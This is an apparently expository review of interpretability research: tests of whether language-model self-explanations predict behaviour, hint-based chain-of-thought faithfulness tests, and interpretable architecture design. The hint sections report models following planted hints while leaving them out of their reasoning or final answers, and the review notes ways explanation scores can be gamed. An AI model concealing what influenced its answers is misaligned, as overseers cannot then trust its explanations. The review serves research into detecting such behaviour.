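Tracing a circuit takes access to a network's internals and a lot of expert work, whereas a chatbot will explain any answer on request. It may write the explanation before answering, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation. Researchers mainly score these explanations by testing whether a reader can use them to predict the model's other answers, or by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

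### Predicting the answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered "yes" to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no" when asked.

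Counterfactual simulatability measures how often such expectations come true. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Human annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing, put the rest to the model and calculated two scores:

precision = remaining questions that the model answers as the reader expects / all remaining questions

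generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

Suppose two questions remain for the BLT explanation, one about finding pork belly and one about finding pepperoni. Only the pepperoni answer matches the reader's expectation, so precision is 1/2. One of the paper's similarity measures is the share of content words that two questions have in common. The content words here are "hard, find, pork, belly, Casablanca" and "hard, find, pepperoni, Casablanca". Three of the six distinct words appear in both questions, so similarity and generality are both 0.5. An explanation that had implications for more varied questions would have higher generality.

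On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision can detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. But it had almost no correlation (0.012) with people's ratings of plausibility. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because the raters' agreement with one another was much higher (0.388). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

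### How much the explanation adds

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline like the one in Hase and Bansal's study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, includes such a baseline. Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from GPT-4's original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be partly chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such a large gain in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is bad for anyone relying on the explanations to oversee a model.

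Language models that made the same kind of predictions seemed to benefit far more. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from the judges being more willing to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, worse than a coin toss, and the study separately recorded how often the judges guessed at all.

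The judges were also poor substitutes for the human participants, since the two groups' yes/no predictions matched only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had the narrower task of deciding what an explanation implies.

### From ALMANACS to newer models

An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), found no overall benefit from explanations, even when the reader was a language model. It uses yes/no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas and harmful requests. It leaves out questions with an objective answer, because a reader could often predict the model's answers to those just by knowing the subject. The test questions also include details that did not appear in the training examples. For each test question, the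 reader, GPT-4, saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that the model would answer "yes".

Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods did better than giving the same ten examples without explanations. The methods included the models' own explanations, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. GPT-4 did improve when the researchers gave it explanations known to be true, so the failure wasn't simply an inability to use explanations.

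Later results are more positive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The reader saw one case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a real case that differed in at most two features. Using such close cases helps to avoid testing knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

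normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Better models may explain part of the difference from *ALMANACS*, which used two small models. But Mills and colleagues selected questions that were hard to predict, and their reader never saw an explanation of a nearly identical case. The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell how much self-explanations have improved.

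### Gains that don't depend on the model's own account

An explanation can help a reader by supplying useful facts about the task, even if it reveals nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained. The gain fell consistently across five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The remaining benefit may also depend partly on information about the model, because two models that give the same answer may have similar reasons.

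Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar for questions about Wikipedia passages. Chains of thought raised a judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 on average. In one case, the judge learned from the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one, which anyone could have noticed by reading the passage carefully. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

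A stand-in reader may also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs tested were correct, so a reader that always chose the correct category would score 0.5. Yet readers given only the task description and the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes, perhaps because the same texts were confusing for both.

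Adding explanations changed scores little, even when their content was very different. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. Both methods scored 0.712 on average. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, where readers did less well on their own.

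Hiding the category names created another shortcut. When the researchers replaced "surgeon" with a label such as "Class 0", the highest-scoring explanation only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method without giving information about how the classifier worked. The stand-in readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. The study also used explanations of separate classifiers, so its results concern the readers more than the quality of self-explanations.

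These problems call for several controls in any study that uses a stand-in reader:

- **The same information without the explanation** gives the baseline.
- **An explanation from another model** shows how much of the gain depends on the model's own account. The other model should have given the same answer.
- **A mismatched or false explanation** shows whether the content matters. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, use explanations from other examples and even from other datasets. Their study measures accuracy on the task itself, but the same control would work for predicting a model.
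- **An explanation that only reveals the label** shows whether the test rewards leaks.

It also helps to include many of the model's mistakes, as Hase and Bansal did, and to report results for each stand-in reader separately. Even with these controls, only a study with people can show that the explanations help them.

### Does the reasoning mention a planted hint?

The second kind of test uses an influence that the researchers add themselves, which gives them partial ground truth. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

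1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example A.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of these cases in which it does.

In a 2025 evaluation of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied by hint, with models acknowledging a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of cases and hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%. A single rate for a model is therefore weak evidence of how it would report a different influence.

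Young also searched for keywords and found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Final answers may also leave out the hint because they are shorter. Keywords are only a rough guide, since reasoning can mention a hint without relying on it.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is a large source of error. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, counts acknowledgements whether or not the answer changed, so its rates aren't comparable with Young's.

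*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint was responsible. Mayne and colleagues note that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to check the reasoning.

### An omission is not a false statement

Zaman and Srivastava object that a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. A chain of thought may leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model used. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful, so they examined those cases with other methods.

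One method replaces the model's reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another method trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For the model with the 60% result, at least half of the testable cases contained a step that affected the answer.

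They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. From a set of samples in which the answer followed the hint, they calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention it:

score at k = 1 − (ways to choose k samples that all omit the hint / ways to choose any k samples)

If 4 out of 16 samples mention the hint, the score is 0.25 for one attempt and 0.73 for four. With the professor hint, one model scored almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. For less conversational hints, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting, more attempts hardly helped the small models. The researchers take this contrast as evidence that some explanations omit the hint only because they are incomplete. But any model that sometimes mentions a hint will score higher with more attempts, while one that almost never does will stay near zero. A score over several attempts also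 doesn't help someone who reads only one explanation.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. They took the reasoning that a model had written with the hint, inserted it after the question without the hint, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = probability with the hinted reasoning − probability with the original reasoning

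With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. So the text was not just added after the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences, and proposes regenerating the reasoning from different points to find where this happens.

Omitting a hint from an explanation doesn't make the other steps false, but the explanation can still mislead, even when its reasoning affected the answer. If a hint leads a model to collect arguments for C, those arguments may then push it towards C, while the reader never learns that the model would otherwise have chosen A. For an auditor looking for improper influences, that omission is a serious failure.

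Different tests therefore measure different properties. Dhaini and colleagues also found that two faithfulness scores for written explanations could disagree substantially. Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting several tests together.

### Training models to do well on the test

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used simulatability as a training reward by rewarding a model for reasoning that let another language model predict what the first would answer without a hint. If the reasoning didn't help, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and then trained on the new version.

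On one set of logic questions, the reader went from detecting 12% of hint-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A reader that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example, a user suggested that eating a husband's doughnut was no big deal. After training, the model wrote that it would normally disapprove but would adjust its response to match the user's view.

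The improvement was much narrower than these figures suggest. Prediction improved by only about 2 points on ordinary follow-up questions. On two of the four datasets, this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on hints in favour of an answer also carried over poorly to hints against one. On a measure that combines detections and false alarms, performance rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against. The model may have learned to report a familiar type of influence more than to describe its reasoning in general. If so, a test that resembles the training would overstate how open the model is about its reasoning.

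### What a high score says about the model's internal process

Suppose a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's age decided it, and readers then correctly predict the model's answers for older and younger patients. If they do better than with the controls, they have good reason to believe that age affects the model's answers roughly as described, at least for similar patients. They still don't know how the network produces that effect. The network might apply a general rule about age or compare each patient with remembered cases, and both processes could give the same answers throughout the test.

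Mayne and colleagues call explanations perfectly faithful if they allow perfect prediction, which defines faithfulness by the model's outputs rather than its internal steps. A low score is also ambiguous, because it may partly reflect inconsistency in the model's answers. One of their models, Qwen3-32B, sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question could have achieved a normalised gain of only 77.8%.

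A high average score also doesn't make each explanation trustworthy. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five language models acting as readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and towards four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The models in these tests also had no obvious reason to hide their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

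Evidence about a model's internal steps has to come from inside the network. Suppose a model's explanation is that it found a capital by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. Correct predictions about Houston would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that had memorised a capital for each city. Arora and colleagues' experiment with the "Texas" neurons is much better evidence for the middle step.

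## Can explanation scores guide the design of architectures?

Most of the experiments described so far score explanations of existing models, but some researchers also use the scores to decide which model to build. They may train several models as usual and keep the one whose explanations score best (selection), use the score to guide an automatic search through possible designs (architecture search), or make an interpretable structure part of training (a constraint). Unlike selection, search and constraints can create models that ordinary training would not produce, including some that score well for the wrong reasons.

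### Choosing among trained models

In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato tested whether match scores help to choose image classifiers. They used photographs of 200 kinds of bird, annotated with boxes, and 534 photographs with or without kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, which experts had outlined where it appeared. Their match score is an AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. It needs no cut-off, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

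Across seven network designs, more accurate networks tended to have higher match scores, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.79 depending on the photographs and the saliency method. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only one of the eight correlations did. On the tree photographs, all match scores were between 0.47 and 0.63, so even the best were not far above chance. Accuracy and match score also rose together during training, but two quantities that both improve over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

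For selection, the researchers combined the two:

selection score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × match score

They trained each network on 20% of the tree photographs, calculated the selection score on another 10% (about 53 pictures) and tested the chosen network on the rest. The candidates were 50 versions of the same network saved during training, so they used the score to choose a stage of training rather than an architecture.

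The gains were small. With the best α for each network, average test accuracy rose by 0.25 to 0.88 percentage points for six of the seven designs and did not rise for the seventh. These figures overstate the benefit because α was chosen after seeing the test results. With α fixed at 0.5, five designs improved and two got worse. Using the match score alone reduced one network's accuracy from 82.2% to 76.9%.

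Some of the differences look like noise. For one network, choosing by match score alone gave 82.3% accuracy when only a tenth of the selection pictures had annotations but 79.9% when all did, although more annotations should not make the choice worse. Another problem is that the maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the weight-randomisation test.

Choosing between architectures is harder, because the saliency method may suit one design better than another, as it did in Bang and colleagues' comparison of 195 classifiers. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a score can change even when the model's function stays the same. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the output of the layer before them. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and the normalisation triples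 this and subtracts 2, a single layer that computes 6x + 1 can replace both without changing the network's answer to any input.

Gradients, SHAP and LIME also give the same explanation for both versions, because they depend only on the function the model computes. But methods that pass importance backwards through the layers by fixed rules can give different explanations. Pahde and colleagues found that merging the layers generally improved the explanation scores of such methods, though how much depended on the aspect of quality they measured. A higher score for one architecture may therefore mean only that the explanation method handles its arrangement of layers well.

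### Searching for architectures with XNAS

Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, used a score to find new designs. Their system, XNAS, designs a small building block that an image classifier repeats many times. The block has six connections, and each can be one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average over neighbouring values, or no connection. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 encodings, some of which describe the same network. A genetic algorithm trains a population of 64 networks, combines and mutates the designs of the most successful ones, and repeats the process.

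Success depends on accuracy and on a score called introspectability. To calculate it, the researchers average the network's activity over all pictures of each class, using every layer, and compare the averages:

introspectability = average over all pairs of classes of (1 − cosine similarity between their average activity)

Suppose a network has two neurons and three classes, with average activities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two classes have a cosine distance of 1, and each is at a distance of 0.29 from the third. Introspectability is (1 + 0.29 + 0.29)/3 = 0.53.

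The score measures how differently a network treats the classes internally, but not whether anyone can tell what the difference is. A classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them could separate "cow" from "no cow" very well and get a high score.

These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

| What the search rewarded | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
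|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy and introspectability | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Both, with introspectability also rewarded in training | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

The best accuracy hardly changed, but the most accurate network did not have the highest introspectability. Carmichael and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between accuracy and introspectability. Accurate networks had more convolutions, while networks with high introspectability had more averaging layers and fewer parameters, and a few of these did no better than random guessing. The median accuracy fell because the search keeps networks from across the trade-off. On the other two datasets, the highest introspectability rose much less, from 0.353 to 0.390 and from 0.301 to 0.317.

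The researchers also tested whether high-scoring networks are easier to debug. They measured how far a network's internal activity for each picture was from the average for the predicted class, and treated a large distance as a sign of doubt. When they discarded the most doubtful predictions, accuracy on the rest rose more for a high-scoring network than for a low-scoring one. When they gave 20% of the pictures wrong labels, checking the most doubtful fifth found about 20% more of the errors with the high-scoring network than with the low-scoring one.

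This is evidence of a practical benefit, but the debugging method relies on the distances that the search increased, so it was likely to work better on those networks. If the high-scoring network was also less accurate, there were more mistakes to discard. Both tests were automatic, so they don't show that a person would understand the network better.

Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that someone could game the introspectability score by adding useless blocks after the final layer. The network would multiply the blocks' output by zero and pass its real answer around them. Because introspectability counts the activity of every layer, the blocks could raise the score by responding differently to each class, without changing any answer. The search could not discover this trick because it could only rearrange a fixed set of operations inside the repeated block, but a search with more freedom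 might discover it.

### Does agreement between explanations make them faithful?

*Tuning for Trustworthiness* (2025) describes a search that instead rewards models on which several attribution methods agree. This is reasonable because if two methods contradict each other about the same question, at least one must be wrong. The reward might also favour simpler models, since most attribution methods are correct for linear models and therefore agree on them.

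But methods can also agree because they share a limitation. In the earlier credit-score example, all complete methods would agree perfectly, regardless of whether a slightly higher score helped or hurt the applicant. Saliency methods that mostly trace edges will agree about where the edges are. Searching for models on which methods agree could therefore turn up models on which they make the same mistake. Planting known features in the candidate models would show whether agreement and correctness rise together.

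*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) instead trains several networks of the same design on different parts of the data and scores how consistent their explanations are. Networks whose output cannot change faster than their input scored higher than ordinary networks with similar accuracy. Their explanations may well be more stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong about some of the networks, as the earlier proof about correlated features showed. Consistent explanations also don't rule out a shortcut that all the networks share.

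### Building sparsity into training

SoLU, the softmax linear unit, was an early attempt to constrain training, introduced in 2022. It is an activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, and it encourages only a few neurons to be active at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) says that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But SoLU's creators also reported evidence that some features may have become harder to see. This might not show up in a count of understandable neurons, because a feature spread thinly across many neurons need not lower the count.

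In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the connections instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

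To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average activity. The researchers measured the size of each resulting circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights connecting those nodes. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the sparsity constraint) that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

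Part of this reduction comes from how they measured size. In a dense model, almost every possible connection between two nodes counts as an edge, while in a sparse model most of those connections have zero weight. Two circuits with the same number of nodes would therefore differ greatly in their number of edges, a problem that counting nodes avoids.

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string.

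A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The researchers found that the complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the account than the circuit's size is, because the account predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

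Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the method will not produce frontier models. An informal post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The team also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the "quotation mark type" signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

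### Drori's critique of the circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, this time counted in nodes, so the result doesn't depend on counting edges. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked understandable, but Drori found four signs that they did not reflect what the models were doing.

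The first sign came from a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but the search could evidently assemble a behaviour from whatever nodes were available.

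Another circuit left out a step the model used. To choose a pronoun, the original model used an attention head that attended mainly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, which worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on words other than names.

Some nodes also changed roles. One node was negatively active on female names in a circuit but positively active on male names in the full model. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labelling these nodes from their activity in the circuit would have given an incorrect description of the model.

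The fourth test used sentences in which both names have the same gender. The search had used only sentences with one male and one female name, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Two rules fit all of those sentences: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works on same-gender sentences. The full model completed 81% of these correctly, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on the same-gender sentences.

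One reason may be that the models normalise their activity before producing an answer. When the search removes most nodes, the total activity shrinks, and the normalisation amplifies what is left. A few nodes that have little effect in the full model can then determine the answer on their own. Keeping the amplification at its original level produced much larger circuits. One model's circuits then generalised better to same-gender sentences, but another's generalised worse.

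Drori stresses that the results show a flaw in the search for circuits and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. They also don't apply exactly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but now thinks that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, since the choice improved the score but may have made the explanations worse. The critique also doesn't undermine the bracket result, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that prediction in the complete model.

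One reply to the post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but the commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments. Another reply returned to the problem of omitted nodes whose effects cancel, and proposed letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to ablate to make the circuit fail. The adversary could expose the omission by ablating only one of two nodes that cancel. It must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

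A third commenter was less worried. They argued that a large random network will contain some useful subnetwork, just as a big enough pile of scrap will contain something that works as a screw, and that this would not prevent anyone from learning what a real screw is for. The reply was that the best-known result about such subnetworks involves training them after finding them, whereas in the studies Drori had cited, a search found subnetworks that worked with their random weights, without training. The commenter conceded the point.

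### Removing weights after training

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether vision transformers become easier to understand after pruning, which means deleting most of a dense model's weights after ordinary training. If pruning made models easier to understand, engineers could use it instead of sparse training, which takes much more compute. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the models' weights and then trained them further to recover accuracy. Because further training can itself change a model, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training.

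The weights did become more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. On Zhang's measure, modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. The extra training alone left it at 0.27.

Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 categories, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that category. The method avoids two of the problems that Drori found, because it limits the amplification from normalisation and requires the circuit to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Among circuits that reproduced their models equally well, the average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned models. The circuits in the pruned models had about a third and a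 ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

These circuits seem to contain what the models need to recognize each category. Removing 70% of a model's weights without retraining it cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all categories, restoring the weights in a category's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

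Other scores would have been misleading. Pruning improved the deletion scores for saliency maps because it made the model fragile, not because the maps explained it better. The model's confidence fell faster as the highlighted pixels were removed, but it also fell faster when pixels were removed in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 in one with 90% of its weights removed. The extra training alone changed most of the scores for neurons, autoencoder features and saliency maps at least as much as removing 70% of the weights did. Without the unpruned copy for comparison, those changes would have looked like effects of pruning.

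Zhang argues that the result differs from Gao and colleagues' because sparse training can organise the computation around few connections, while pruning deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. The studies also used different kinds of model, so testing this explanation would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

### Explaining single weights

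Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search for circuits altogether by asking whether a single weight has an understandable role across all text. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't:

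recovery = 1 − (increase in error with the weight restored where the rule holds / increase in error with the weight removed everywhere)

Inverse is calculated in the same way as recovery, but with the weight restored where the rule does not hold. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing the weight increases the error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule holds reduces the increase to 0.002, and restoring it only where the rule does not hold reduces the increase to 0.009. Recovery is then 0.8 and inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions in the text. This design penalises the overly broad descriptions that detection scores often fail to penalise.

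| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed on one new text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match either column. The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. It suggests that sparse training changed the model in a way that does not depend on any search for circuits. The percentages are less certain because they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

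Most nonzero weights still failed, even in the best model. Some may have roles that these rules can't express, because most of the rules involve only a single word or its immediate neighbour. A passing rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could train models to increase the share of understandable weights. Such training could favour weights that respond to single words, even if the model as a whole became no easier to follow.

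### Making the explanation part of the prediction

A different kind of constraint requires the model to calculate its answer from the explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, do this with networks they call PiNets. A PiNet first produces a coefficient for every pixel, which serves as the saliency map, and then adds up the results:

output = a + b × sum over all pixels of (coefficient × pixel value)

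Here a and b are numbers that the network learns. The network calculates its output from each pixel's contribution to this sum, so nobody has to estimate those contributions afterwards.

The researchers tested PiNets on artificial pictures of simple shapes, in which the network had to detect triangles. One version, which used a very simple component to produce the coefficients, was highly accurate, but its maps marked the triangles hardly better than chance. It had apparently computed the answer in its early layers and then spread it over the pixels as coefficients that added up to the right total. The maps correctly recorded the final sum but gave no useful information about what the network had recognised.

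Other versions used a component that preserves the layout of the picture, and their maps did mark the triangles. Before adjustment, these maps were better than Grad-CAM's. When the researchers chose the best cut-off for each method, PiNets needed further techniques, such as averaging several networks, to match Grad-CAM. Training with correct maps for 25 pictures, about 3% of the training set, improved the explanations substantially without reducing accuracy. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

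In a more realistic test, a PiNet learned to estimate the flooded area in satellite images, with only each image's total flooded area as a training label. Its map of the water had an IoU of 0.256 with human annotations, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on those annotations. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. A reader can see how the pixels add up to an answer, but not why a particular pixel received its coefficient.

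In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. Just before the model produces each token, a layer divides its internal activity into contributions from these concepts and from a remainder. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score for each possible token, and amplifying or suppressing a concept changes the model's output.

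The training also addresses the main objection to removal scores. Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing text with some tokens hidden, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and the constraint seems to reduce performance only slightly. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of compute, the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results are good evidence that interpretable models need not be much less capable, and the penalty is far smaller than that of sparse weights.

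Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models became more interpretable. They predicted the concepts more accurately, separated known concepts from the remainder more cleanly, and relied more on the concepts for their predictions. These measures are close to what the models were trained to do, so they mainly show that the constraint worked. As with PiNets, an exact sum at the last step does not show how the earlier layers detected the concepts. The sum would still be exact if the model had learned a shortcut for detecting the concept "medical advice".

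### How to tell whether the model improved

To show that using a score made a model easier to understand, researchers need to compare it with a model trained without the score but with the same data, computing and accuracy. Otherwise, the score may rise because the model became smaller or less accurate, which may explain some of XNAS's results. Drori's sparse and dense models come close to such a pair, as do Zhang's pruned model and its unpruned copy. When researchers use a score to select models, the equivalent test is to select them by a match score calculated with the annotations attached to the wrong pictures. If this improves test accuracy just as much, the annotations were not responsible for the improvement.

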